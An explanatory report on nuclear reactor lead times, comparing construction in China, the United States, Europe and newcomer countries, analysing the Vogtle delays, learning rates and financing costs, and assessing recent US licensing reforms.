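China is building far more reactors than any other country. It has 64 operable reactors with a capacity of 64 GW and 37 under construction with about 42 GW, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). The rest of the world is building 36. Hangül's *Elektrikte yenilenebilir üretim küreselde nükleeri geçti* (2026) reports that 234 reactors were under construction worldwide at the peak in the late 1970s.

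China's cabinet, the State Council, has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022. One batch of ten, in April 2025, was a programme of 200 billion yuan ($29 billion). Construction has followed more slowly:

| Year | Construction starts in China | Starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 5 |
| 2023 | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | 6 | 3 |
| 2025 | 9 | 2 or 3 |

(The World Nuclear Association leaves out a South Korean reactor that Schneider's survey counts in 2025.) With about 40 reactors approved and 25 started in four years, some 15 approved reactors still await first concrete, enough for nearly two years of construction starts at the 2025 pace. Most of the starts outside China were Russian projects. The Chinese and Russian industries began 51 of the 52 reactors started worldwide from 2020 to 2025.

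The IEA expects China to have 100 GW of nuclear capacity by around 2030. To reach that, China would have to finish 36 of the 42 GW now under construction. If each takes six years, the nine reactors begun in 2025 will not be ready until 2031, so China will probably reach 100 GW a little after 2030.

Starting construction on nine reactors a year adds roughly 10 GW of future capacity annually. At that rate, it would take nine years to start enough reactors to match the 90 GW that AI data centres are expected to add by the end of the decade, and six more years to finish the last batch. China does not get most of its new electricity from reactors either. In 2025 it connected two reactors totalling 2.5 GW, and in the first 11 months of that year about 275 GW of solar panels. A gigawatt of solar produces only about a seventh as much electricity as a gigawatt of nuclear, but Schneider and colleagues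 estimate that the new panels could still generate around 15 times as much as the two reactors.

### The years before first concrete

Ritchie could not find data on the planning stage for a large sample of reactors, so any estimate of how long planning takes has to be based on individual cases.

In China, the backlog of approved reactors suggests that about two years pass between national approval and first concrete. Companies also have to survey and prepare the site before approval. If that takes one to three years, which is a rough guess, the whole process takes eight to 12 years, including three to five before construction starts.

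Countries that return to building after a long gap take much longer. The owners of Vogtle 4 applied for a licence in 2008, five years before first concrete and 16 years before the reactor joined the grid. Flamanville 3 took 20 years from the choice of the site in 2004. In 2008 the British government invited companies to build new reactors, and construction at Hinkley Point C began ten years later. If the first reactor there opens in 2030, the whole process will have taken 22 years.

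France's next reactors, of a revised design called EPR2, may not be much quicker to build. Infodujour's *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre* (2026) confirms that the date for the first has already slipped by three years to 2038, 16 years after President Emmanuel Macron announced them. A reactor may also not reach full power as soon as it is connected to the grid. Flamanville 3 took another year to do so, in December 2025, and was due to shut down again in autumn 2026 for repairs that include a new lid for the reactor vessel.

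For newcomers, the agreement with a foreign supplier is a convenient place to start the clock, though the decision to go nuclear comes earlier.

| First plant | Agreement | First concrete | First power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2009 | 2012 | 2020 | 11 years |
| Egypt | 2015 | 2022 | Due in 2028 | 13 years, if on time |
| Bangladesh | 2011 | 2017 | Expected by September 2027 | Up to 16 years |
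| Turkey | 2010 | 2018 | Expected by September 2027 | Up to 17 years |

The *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (World Nuclear Association, 2026) gives the expected dates for Bangladesh and Turkey. Both plants were originally due to open in 2023, and Egypt's in 2026. The Emirates published their nuclear policy in 2008, which brings their total to 12 years. Poland decided in 2009 to build its first plant and expects to start construction in the next year or two, so it will have spent about 18 years preparing.

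| Where the reactor is built | Before first concrete | Construction | Total | Is "a decade" right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3–5 years | 5–7 years | 8–12 years | Yes for the total, too long for construction |
| A returning country, such as the United States, France or Britain | 3–10 years | 10–17 years | 16–22 years | Too short for the total, and often for construction |
| A newcomer | 3–8 years from the agreement | 6–10 years | 11–17 years | About right or slightly long for construction, too short for the total |

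Even some experienced builders need more than a decade to prepare for and build a reactor. Russia's four large reactors took eight to ten and a half years to construct, and South Korea's newest took more than eight. A few years of preparation bring the total for either country to between 11 and 15 years. The World Nuclear Association allows for such waits by calling a reactor "planned" if it expects it to enter operation within about 15 years.

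## Why reactors in the United States and Europe run late

Reactors ordered in the United States and western Europe this century have taken ten to 17 years to build, longer than planned. A 2006 schedule for the AP1000, the 1.1 GW Westinghouse design used at Vogtle in Georgia, allowed five years from order to commercial operation, including three and a half years after first concrete (cited in Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*). Each of the two new Vogtle reactors took more than ten years. Much of the extra time went on waiting for parts and decisions or redoing work.

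### What has to wait for what

A large reactor goes up in a fairly fixed order. For an AP1000 the main steps are:

1. Excavation. Crews dig the foundations while factories start on the large prefabricated sections, or modules. With the other preparations, this takes more than a year.
2. Base slab. Workers pour the concrete on which the reactor building will stand, and construction officially begins.
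3. Containment and large modules. A crane lowers the modules through the open top of the steel containment vessel. The one that surrounds the steam generators weighs over 1,000 tonnes.
4. Reactor vessel. The crane sets it into a cavity inside another of the modules.
5. Lid and roof tank. A domed lid closes the containment, and a tank of water for emergency cooling goes on the roof.
6. Piping and cabling. Welders and electricians start earlier wherever they can get in, but they have to finish every pipe that will be under pressure before the tests.
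7. Testing. A cold test puts the pipes under high pressure to find leaks. A hot test then simulates normal temperatures and pressures, still without fuel.
8. Fuel loading, the first chain reaction and connection to the grid.

Westinghouse expected the modules to save time, because a factory can build them while crews are still excavating the site. But the heavy lifts have to happen in a strict order, so one late module can delay every lift after it.

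Small faults can also cause longer delays the later they are found. Suppose an inspector rejects a weld in a cooling pipe. If the pipe is still within reach, a welder cuts out the joint and redoes it, and the site loses a few days of one crew's time. If electricians have since hung cables in front of the pipe, they must remove them before the repair and put them back afterwards. If the fault is found just before the cold test, the repair delays that test, the hot test and fuel loading, while thousands of people stay on the payroll. American engineers called such rework a "triple penalty" because the owner pays for the work, for its removal, and for the same work again (Benson 2022, *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*).

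Many people work from the same drawings, so one mistake can delay several of them. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that finds a wrong tolerance on a drawing and sends it back to the reactor vendor. The supplier's factory loses time, the crew on site waits for the component, and the plant opens later. The owner then pays for the idle hours at the factory and on site, as well as the extra interest, and may even pay the vendor's engineers to correct their own drawing.

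### Vogtle

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2002 | Westinghouse applies for approval of the AP1000 design |
| 2006 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it, but Westinghouse goes on amending it |
| 2008 | Vogtle's owners apply for a licence |
| March 2009 | Georgia's utility regulators approve the project |
| August 2009 | The NRC grants a site permit |
| December 2011 | The NRC approves the amended design |
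| February 2012 | The NRC grants the licences |
| March and November 2013 | First concrete for Unit 3, then Unit 4 |
| 2016–2017 | Original target for opening both |
| March 2017 | Westinghouse goes bankrupt |
| July 2023 | Unit 3 enters commercial operation |
| April 2024 | Unit 4 enters commercial operation |

Georgia Power, the largest owner, started work on the site in 2009 without a complete design, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That year, experts on the state regulator's staff testified that the company was already behind on permits and that its first progress report gave an "incomplete and distorted picture" of the costs. By 2012, before anyone had poured the first nuclear-grade concrete, the owners and builders were disputing $58 million for excavation and $800 million for delays in regulatory approvals.

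Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer at MIT, blames the delays on "a very unwise rush to build a plant before completing the detailed design". In *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026), he attributes the rush to commercial pressure and to government incentives that were due to expire. The owners' licences covered one approved version of the AP1000, so changes to it needed the NRC's permission. Spangler and colleagues counted 187 amendment requests between 2012 and 2022, spread over almost all of construction. The American Nuclear Society's *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* argues that the delay was predictable as early as December 2011, when the NRC approved the amended design.

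At V.C. Summer, a project in South Carolina to build two more AP1000s, the engineering company Bechtel reported that "the issued design is often not constructible", meaning that crews often could not build what the drawings showed.

The modules caused problems at both sites. NRC inspectors found inadequate quality checks at the Louisiana factory that made many of them, and modules reached Vogtle late, incomplete or both. Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* reports that between 40 and 80 per cent of the components workers tested there failed, depending on the period. Suppliers also had little recent practice. Makers of pumps, valves and cables must meet special quality standards to sell to nuclear plants, and many had stopped doing so because no plants were under construction.

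The builders also had to assemble a workforce in a country that had hardly built a reactor for 30 years, while a strong economy offered skilled workers plenty of other jobs. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy lists absenteeism and high staff turnover among the results. In 2020 and 2021, crews at Vogtle took 13 or 14 hours to do every ten hours of planned work.

Westinghouse had promised a fixed price, so it had to cover the overruns, which bankrupted it. Its parent, Toshiba, paid Vogtle's owners $3.7 billion to end its guarantee, and Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over management of the project. V.C. Summer's owners stopped construction in August 2017 after spending over $9 billion. Finishing the two reactors could have brought the total to $24 billion.

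Georgia's regulators let the Vogtle project continue in January 2018, based on opening dates of November 2021 for Unit 3 and November 2022 for Unit 4. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), by outside monitors who had followed the project for five years, calls those dates "never achievable". In June 2018, the monitors thought March 2023 and March 2024 were more likely. Unit 3 opened four months later than they had predicted, and Unit 4 one month later.

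That forecast was unusually accurate for a project of this kind, so bad luck is a poor excuse for the later delays. Georgia Power estimated that Covid delayed the project by four months at most. The monitors thought that managers overstated progress. Managers would postpone planned work so that they could announce the start of the next milestone, and then had to go back and finish it.

The Associated Press calculated in Fortune (2023) that the owners would pay $31 billion, including financing. Toshiba's payment brings the total to nearly $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. The overnight cost (the cost without interest) was about $11,000 per kilowatt, or $24 billion for the two reactors, so financing probably accounts for most of the remaining $11 billion. Spangler and colleagues describe the $31 billion as excluding financing, but this is probably a mistake, since the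 monitors' figures without financing come to only about $21 billion.

### The same designs in China

The AP1000 was late in China too. The World Nuclear Association's *SANMEN 1* page, part of a database that uses IAEA data, dates first concrete at the first Chinese unit to 19 April 2009 and grid connection to 30 June 2018. The unit took nine years and two months, only about a year less than at Vogtle. Its builders had planned to reach commercial operation in about four and a half years. The next three Chinese AP1000s were almost as late.

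These delays had familiar causes. The coolant pumps needed a redesign and new tests, and engineers revised the plans after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Even after Sanmen 1 completed its hot tests in June 2017, it did not begin loading fuel until April 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese AP1000 reaches full power operation*.

Sanmen was delayed nearly as long as Vogtle despite having different regulators, courts and workers, which suggests that the American ones were not the main cause of Vogtle's delay. The newness of the design seems to have been a big part of the problem in both countries, although the American version also had to meet a stricter rule on aircraft impacts. Sanmen's first two reactors cost 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion), which was 54 per cent over the 2008 estimate but only about a fifth of what Vogtle cost.

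The record of the EPR, a larger French design, suggests more strongly that the delays come from building in Europe. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 began construction in 2005 and was due to open in 2009, but it didn't reach the grid until 2022. That took 17 years, as long as Flamanville 3. Taishan 1 in China started after both, in November 2009, and in 2018 became the first EPR to supply a grid. It was also slow, at more than eight years, but the two European units took about twice as long.

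Bloomberg's *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn’t Living Up to the Hype* (2026) traces Europe's difficulties to the slump after Chernobyl, which weakened both expertise and the supply industry. The builders of Hinkley Point C in England could learn from three earlier EPR projects, but its first reactor will have taken about 12 years if it opens in 2030. Experience with a design abroad therefore seems to give a country only limited help.

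### What studies of the causes have found

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined which costs had grown at American plants. They cited cost accounts showing that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Concrete and steel contributed much less. According to those accounts, most of the growth came from reviews, inspections, tests and other work to prove that the plant meets its requirements. Productivity on nuclear sites has also fallen faster than in American construction generally. Buongiorno, who took part in the study, says stricter safety standards explain some but not all of the rise in cost.

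Forsyth and colleagues, a team led from MIT, asked who causes overruns and who gets paid for them. They compared two standard cost models of an American reactor that entered service in 1987. The well-run version took 72 months and cost $1.46 billion before interest, while the typical version took 98 months and cost $2.53 billion. The gap was 26 months and, with interest, $1.31 billion. They used equations to divide it among the companies and authorities involved.

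| | Share of extra cost caused | Share of extra cost received | Delay caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 41% | 38% | 7.2 months |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 31% | 5.0 months |
| Regulator | 22% | None | 3.4 months |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 13% | 10.4 months |
| Lenders | None | 18% | None |

In the model, rework accounts for nearly half of the extra cost but less than a third of the delay. Late equipment causes the most delay but adds little to the cost, partly because the model assumes an interest rate of only 4 per cent.

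These results come from a model, and some follow fairly directly from its assumptions, most clearly the regulator's share. Forsyth and colleagues attribute all rework that results from an unfinished design to the regulator, and this rework makes up about 17 of the regulator's 22 percentage points. That may be fair for the 1970s and 1980s, when the NRC ordered changes to plants already under construction, but at Vogtle the owners chose to start building before the design was finished. If the designers and managers caused this rework instead, the regulator's share would fall to 5 per cent or less and theirs would rise to nearly 60 per cent. Assuming that subcontractors are of average skill, rather than somewhat better, raises their share from 26 to 38 per cent.

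The model's finding that some companies pay for overruns that others cause is easier to believe, and it helps explain the lawsuits. Under a fixed-price contract, the model's subcontractors lose about $61 million because of other people's mistakes, and they would probably sue to get it back. A cost-plus contract, which pays each company its costs plus a percentage, removes the need to sue but gives companies no reward for working faster. Forsyth and colleagues conclude that the owner has to supervise the work closely whichever contract it signs. In an older American sample, plants whose owners managed their own construction had 35 per cent lower overnight costs than the rest.

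Benson's theory is that local governments with real power will slow a reactor down, because its risks are local while its benefits are spread over the whole country. He used technical data on the world's reactors, including coolant pressure, vessel size and type of containment, to estimate how long each should have taken to build. Reactors in politically decentralised countries took longer than these estimates. One standard deviation more decentralisation was associated with 9.5 per cent more construction time, or about eight months for a typical one-gigawatt reactor.

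The effect disappeared in Benson's strictest test, which compared only reactors of the same model. An unmeasured difference in design may have caused the effect, or the test may have had too little variation between countries to detect it, because many models exist in only one country or a few similar ones. Benson leaves the question open. Even if the effect is real, eight months is short compared with Vogtle's seven-year delay.

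He also found that Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan have built much faster than the size and complexity of their reactors would predict. In his analysis, larger reactors take longer to build, although Ritchie saw no clear link in the raw figures.

### What a delay costs in interest

The owner of a reactor pays for years before it has any electricity to sell, and it pays interest on that money, or owes its investors a return. If it spends a sum *C* in equal parts at the end of each of *n* years, at an interest rate *r*, the total by opening day is

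$$F = \frac{C}{n} \times \frac{(1+r)^n - 1}{r}$$

For $10 billion of spending this gives:

| Construction time | Total at 4% interest | Total at 8% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $10.8 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 10 years | $12.0 billion | $14.5 billion |
| 17 years, as at Flamanville | $13.9 billion | $19.9 billion |

At 8 per cent interest, taking ten years instead of five to build a reactor adds $2.8 billion to its cost, even if it needs no extra materials, compared with $1.2 billion at 4 per cent. China's reactors get low-interest state loans, so a delay there costs less.

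Delays near the end are the most expensive, because the owner has borrowed nearly everything by then. If a plant has cost $11.7 billion after five years and then stands finished but idle for a year, it costs another $940 million, or $2.6 million a day. Even a single failed weld can therefore be expensive if it delays the cold test.

The table understates the cost of delay because it is based on the same construction cost for slow and fast plants. During a delay, the owner keeps paying engineers, guards and crane drivers, and the mistakes that caused the delay usually cost money too. Benson cites earlier research across many countries that found a correlation of 0.48 between construction time and overnight cost.

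### Does repetition help?

The usual remedy is to choose one finished design and build it repeatedly. The drawings are then complete before construction starts, suppliers can invest in the right tools, and a welder who has made a joint at one site can make the same joint at the next. Buongiorno says China now concentrates on two designs, and the World Nuclear Association also links the country's short construction times to standard reactors built in series.

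China's second series of AP1000s is the best evidence. These reactors, a local version called the CAP1000, began construction from 2022 onwards. Spangler and colleagues compared the average number of days from first concrete to each milestone:

| Milestone | First series, begun 2009–2010 | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| First large module in place | 143 days | 74 days |
| Reactor vessel in place | 1,249 days | 547 days |
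| Lid on the containment | 1,641 days | 797 days |
| Connection to the grid | 3,205 days | None had reached it by mid-2025 |

Builders fitted the lid on the second series of reactors in half the time it took on the first. In the first series, that point came only about halfway through construction, and cabling, piping and tests took up the rest. The new reactors will take about six and a half years in all if this remaining work takes as long as before, or a little over four if it also takes half the time. A total nearer the lower figure is plausible, because the problem with the coolant pumps should not recur. The first of the new reactors are due in 2027.

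Two units of a larger Chinese derivative, the CAP1400, have been finished at Shidao Bay, and Spangler and colleagues cite the first unit's 5.4 years as a sign of progress. That was faster than Sanmen, but the second unit was no faster than the first. The two units took 1,959 and 1,961 days, based on the dates in the World Nuclear Association's *SHIDAOWAN 2A* page and its companion for Unit 1. Both start dates carry a warning that first concrete may have been poured up to a year earlier, so each unit could have taken more than six years.

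Vogtle provides a little evidence of improvement from one reactor to the next. Unit 4 cost about 20 per cent less than Unit 3 and passed key tests 38 to 76 per cent faster, according to the US Department of Energy report *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (Kozeracki, Scott and colleagues, 2024). The dates of Unit 4's construction milestones show no steady improvement, but the two units shared a workforce, so problems at one delayed the other.

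The longer record is worse. Economists measure learning by how much the cost falls each time an industry doubles the number of units it has built. If the *n*th plant costs

$$C_n = C_1 \times n^{\beta}$$

then the learning rate is 1 − 2<sup>β</sup>, and a rate of 20 per cent means that each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth. A survey that Benson cites found average rates of 23 per cent for solar panels, 15 per cent for gas turbines and 12 per cent for wind turbines. For nuclear plants it found four studies, with results from 5.8 per cent down to minus 38, which means that costs rose by 38 per cent with each doubling. (The minus 38 is for France, and later research with better data suggests that it exaggerates the rise.)

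Factory-made equipment was only about a fifth of the base cost of an American reactor in the 1980s. The rest was mostly work on site, where crews change and the weather interferes. Reactors are also built in small numbers. General Electric and its licensees have built 99 boiling-water reactors, in many variants, while the company has sold more than 1,100 of one class of gas turbine since 1990. A manufacturer with sales like that can offer several models and still get plenty of practice at each. Reactor builders have too few orders to do the same, which is the best argument for choosing one design.

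Some studies do find learning under the right conditions. One found a learning rate of about 10 per cent when the same engineering firm built the same design. An older American study found that cost and construction time each fell by 7 per cent when a firm doubled its number of plants. American utilities rarely met these conditions, because four reactor suppliers sold designs that about 20 engineering firms adapted to each customer's wishes. France had one supplier and one customer, and its costs and delays grew less.

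Spangler and colleagues expect future plants to do far better than this record. In their moderate scenario, the second American AP1000 plant, with two reactors, takes seven years to build and costs $10,000 per kilowatt, and the fourth takes five and a half years and costs $6,200. Going from two plants to four is one doubling, so a learning rate of 10 per cent would bring the cost down only to $9,000, and a rate of 7 per cent would bring the construction time down only to six and a half years. The forecast therefore depends on large one-off savings from a finished design, working suppliers and better management, on top of what builders learn through repetition. Such savings are possible, since Vogtle wasted so much, but nobody has yet achieved them in the United States. Spangler and colleagues say openly that they want to change the narrative about nuclear costs, and three of them work for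 Alva Energy, a nuclear company. Power Magazine doubts that repetition could cut the cost enough to compete, because the design itself is expensive.

Even if the optimists are right that later reactors will be cheaper and faster to build, each utility has a reason to let others go first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear* (2025) proposes that utilities and large customers order one design together and share the costs and risks. Vanessa Chan, an official there, compared this to how Boeing collected orders for its 787 airliner. Utility Dive quotes her as saying that spreading the costs over the whole series would leave "no benefit to waiting for the fifth project". The orders would also have to follow one another closely to keep experienced workers. Vogtle's last reactor opened in April 2024, and the longer its welders and engineers go without a new site, the more of them may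 retire or find other work.

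## Whether faster licensing would bring reactors sooner

Building a commercial reactor in the United States requires permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and many people in the industry blame the wait for that permission when a reactor takes a decade. If they are right, Congress or a president could shorten that time by speeding up licensing.

Joe Dominguez, head of Constellation, the largest operator of nuclear plants in the United States, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem and complained of having to answer "silly questions, not the important ones" (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). He was at the White House in May 2025 to watch President Trump sign several orders. One of them, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), sets out the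 reformers' case at length.

Trump points out that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that their owners went on to finish, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. He blames the NRC for charging applicants by the hour, which rewards slow reviews, and for making plants guard against radiation doses smaller than people get from nature. He also wants strict limits on design changes that the NRC demands after construction has begun, and simpler hearings and environmental reviews. Reformers dislike the current hearings and reviews because opponents can use them to delay a project or take it to court. More broadly, he complains that the NRC weighs the risks of a reactor but not the risks of doing without one, since a coal or gas plant may supply the power instead and its pollution also harms people.

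The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NRC has approved far more than two reactors. It licensed 14 large ones between 2012 and 2018. Vogtle's owners finished two, V.C. Summer's owners abandoned two partway through construction, and nobody started the other ten. Companies with licences had little reason to build because gas was cheap, demand for electricity was flat and Vogtle was running far over budget.

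### How a reactor gets its licence

Most of the new designs now under review are taking the older, two-step route, in which the owner first gets a construction permit and then an operating licence. One example is Long Mott, a 320 MW plant that the chemical company Dow and the reactor developer X-energy want to build at a Dow factory in Texas. In the table below, the application and acceptance dates come from the NRC's *Long Mott Energy, LLC*, the dates of the two reviews from Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*, and the dates of the early talks and the permit from Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*.

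| Step | What happens | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|
| Early talks | The developer explains its design to NRC staff, with no deadline | From 2018 |
| Application | The owner submits its safety and environmental reports | 31 March 2025 |
| Acceptance | Staff check that the application is complete enough to review | 12 May 2025 |
| Environmental review | Staff assess the effects on water, wildlife and neighbours | Finished in May 2026 |
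| Safety review | Staff write a safety evaluation, and an independent committee of experts comments on it | Finished in October 2026 |
| Permit | The NRC makes the final decision after a hearing | 9 November 2026 |
| Operating licence | The owner applies again, and must succeed before it can load fuel | Still to come |

The NRC has to hold a hearing on a construction permit even if nobody objects. Neighbours and campaign groups can also challenge an application. A licensing board decides whether their objections are specific enough to deserve a separate hearing and, if so, hears both sides much as a court would. The NRC acknowledges in The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) that these contested hearings often took years.

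Environmental reviews have also been slow. The usual environmental impact statement took three to six years for earlier commercial plants, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. For Long Mott, the NRC first did a shorter environmental assessment, only to determine whether the plant was likely to have significant effects. Staff concluded that it was not, partly because the site is already industrial and the plant needs little water. Otherwise, they would have had to start on the full statement.

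Instead of licensing a plant in two steps, an owner can apply for a combined licence to build and operate it. Vogtle's owners waited about four years for theirs. A combined licence settles most questions before construction, but it ties the builder to one approved design, which is why Vogtle's builders needed so many amendments. Under the two-step process, a construction permit lets the owner start from a preliminary design, but the NRC may object to the final design after much of the plant has been built.

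Since April 2026 developers have had a third option, called Part 53 after its place in the federal rules. The older rules were written for water-cooled reactors and require equipment that a reactor cooled by helium or liquid sodium may not need. Part 53 instead lets applicants propose their own measures of risk (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). They then calculate how likely various accidents are and use the results to decide which equipment needs the strictest standards.

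### Deadlines for the regulator

Congress began this reform before Trump returned to office. It told the NRC in 2019 to write rules for advanced reactors, and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). The act also required the NRC to license reactors efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power.

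Trump's order added an 18-month deadline for the NRC to decide on a new reactor, which the NRC can pause only if the applicant is at fault. If the NRC takes longer, it loses money because its hourly fees are capped. The order also gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. The main changes so far concern evidence, hearings and the environment.

On 22 October the NRC finalised a rule that lets developers reuse test data from reactors they have built for the Energy Department or the military. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls it the first major reactor rule to become final under the order. Developers still have to show how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor.

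The hearing rule followed within two weeks. It gives the most complex cases 18 months, simpler ones 12 and the simplest six. Hearings used to wait until NRC staff finished their technical review, but will now start as soon as a board accepts an objection. The NRC's general counsel promised that the hearing will never be the slowest part of licensing. The rule covers proceedings announced from 3 December 2026 onwards, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), so nobody knows yet whether boards will meet the deadlines.

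The NRC has settled many questions in advance to shorten environmental reviews. National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) reports that the agency looked at 119 issues and found that 100 of them, such as noise, have small or beneficial effects at any plant that stays within set limits, so such a plant no longer needs its own study of them. Another 17 still require a study for each plant, and the NRC left out the last two because the science is uncertain.

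In July 2026 the NRC proposed to go much further by considering mainly radiation, which would remove dust, noise and ordinary water pollution from its reviews. Applicants could write the reviews themselves under NRC supervision, and the public would no longer see drafts, according to another article in National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* series (2026).

### Radiation rules

Radiation protection is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Under this model, giving 1,000 people one unit of radiation each causes as many cancers as giving ten people 100 units each. The NRC sets a maximum dose but also requires plants to keep exposure below it, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The maximum for the public is 100 millirem a year, about a third of what the average American gets from natural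 sources.

The word "reasonably" in ALARA is supposed to take account of cost, so reformers are not quite right to say that these rules have no cost limit. But ALARA sets no number at which an engineer can stop. If a wall one metre thick keeps the dose to a tenth of the maximum, an inspector can still ask why it isn't thicker. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, calls this a "moving target" in WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

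Trump's order called the linear model scientifically unsound and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC considered setting a dose below which radiation counts as safe, but concluded that the evidence doesn't support one. So in July 2026 it proposed to drop ALARA while keeping the linear model and the main dose limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that keeping the model makes the rule easier to defend in court, since the NRC had reached the same conclusion about the model in 2021.

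In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that workers and neighbours could receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replies that the limits will not change. He expects little change at existing plants, but thinks designers of new reactors will know sooner how much shielding they need. That might save money on concrete and some time during design, but it would do little about delays from late components or failed welds.

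### The pilot programme

Test reactors can bypass the NRC because the Energy Department can authorise reactors that don't sell electricity. In a second order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the department to approve at least three reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of achieving a self-sustaining chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026.

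Four reactors got there in time. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL, Fourth DOE-Authorized Advanced Reactor* (2026) lists them:

| Developer | Reactor | Site | First chain reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear | Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Valar Atomics | Ward 250 | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | 18 June |
| Deployable Energy | Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
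| Aalo Atomics | Aalo-X | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July, at 12.20 a.m. |

Only Valar's reactor was outside the national laboratories, and Deployable Energy's belonged to a separate scheme. The Department of Energy (2026) says Aalo needed only eight months from ground-breaking, and presents the result as proof that regulatory reform works.

But these reactors are a long way from being power plants. Engineers describe a chain reaction by a number *k*, the ratio of fissions in one generation of neutrons to those in the generation before. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and at exactly 1 it sustains itself. A reactor can reach 1 while producing almost no heat, and at least three of the four did so in zero-power tests. POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical Under DOE* (2026) reports that Valar had been aiming to produce power by 4 July.

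Ward 250's first planned power level is 100 kilowatts of heat, about 1/33,000 of what a large reactor produces. Its residual heat just after shutdown would be about 6 kilowatts, roughly the output of two or three electric kettles, so it hardly faces the cooling problem that makes nuclear plants so elaborate. The pilot programme shows that small companies can build test reactors quickly when the authorities want them to, but they will still need NRC licences to sell power.

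### How long the latest reviews took

Kemmerer, a 345 MW plant in Wyoming, was the first real test of the NRC's faster licensing. Its developer is TerraPower, which Bill Gates chairs, and its Natrium design uses liquid sodium as a coolant. TerraPower applied in March 2024, and the NRC approved the permit on 4 March 2026 (NRC, 2026).

Power Magazine reports that the NRC saved nine months, while the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* reports five. Both can be right if they count to different points. The original schedule allowed 27 months from acceptance of the application in May 2024. Staff finished their technical review in about 18 months, nine months under that limit, but the environmental and legal steps and the final decision brought the total to nearly 22, about five months under.

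| | Kemmerer | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|
| Application to permit | About 23 months | 19 months |
| Acceptance to permit | About 22 months | Just under 18 months |
| Talks with the NRC before applying | More than 2 years | About 7 years |

Nieh says in the Port Lavaca Wave that the NRC "delivered on the 18-month schedule" for Long Mott. The NRC finished three days early if the 18 months began when it accepted the application for review, but about six weeks late if they began when Dow's subsidiary applied. Trump's order counts from "the first required step in the regulatory process", which could mean either date.

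Neither review period includes the developer's earlier talks with the NRC. TerraPower's chief executive says in World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* that his team had worked with NRC staff for over four years, about half of them before it applied. X-energy began its talks in 2018. The regulator isn't to blame for all of that time, since developers would have spent much of it designing their reactors anyway. But a deadline for reviews may move some of the questions into the years before the review begins.

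It is also hard to say how much of the improvement is due to Trump. TerraPower applied under President Biden, and its first schedule, 27 months, was already much shorter than Vogtle's four years. The NRC brought its target forward in July 2025, two months after the order. X-energy's chief executive credits six years of reforms by Congress as well as the NRC's own work.

### How much of the lead time is licensing

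We can compare three projects by counting the time from when each owner applies for a licence. The second is the hypothetical reactor from the start of this report, whose permit takes three years.

| Project | Application to full operation | Licence review | Total with an 18-month review | Total with no review at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 4 | 16 years | 4 years | 13.5 years | 12 years |
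| Invented reactor | 10 years | 3 years | 8.5 years | 7 years |
| Kemmerer, if it opens in 2030 as planned | About 6 years | 2 years | About 5.5 years | About 4 years |

Licensing takes a quarter to a third of total project time, and limiting it to 18 months would shorten these projects by roughly 8 to 16 per cent. Vogtle would have been finished two and a half years sooner, a worthwhile gain, but would still have taken more than a decade.

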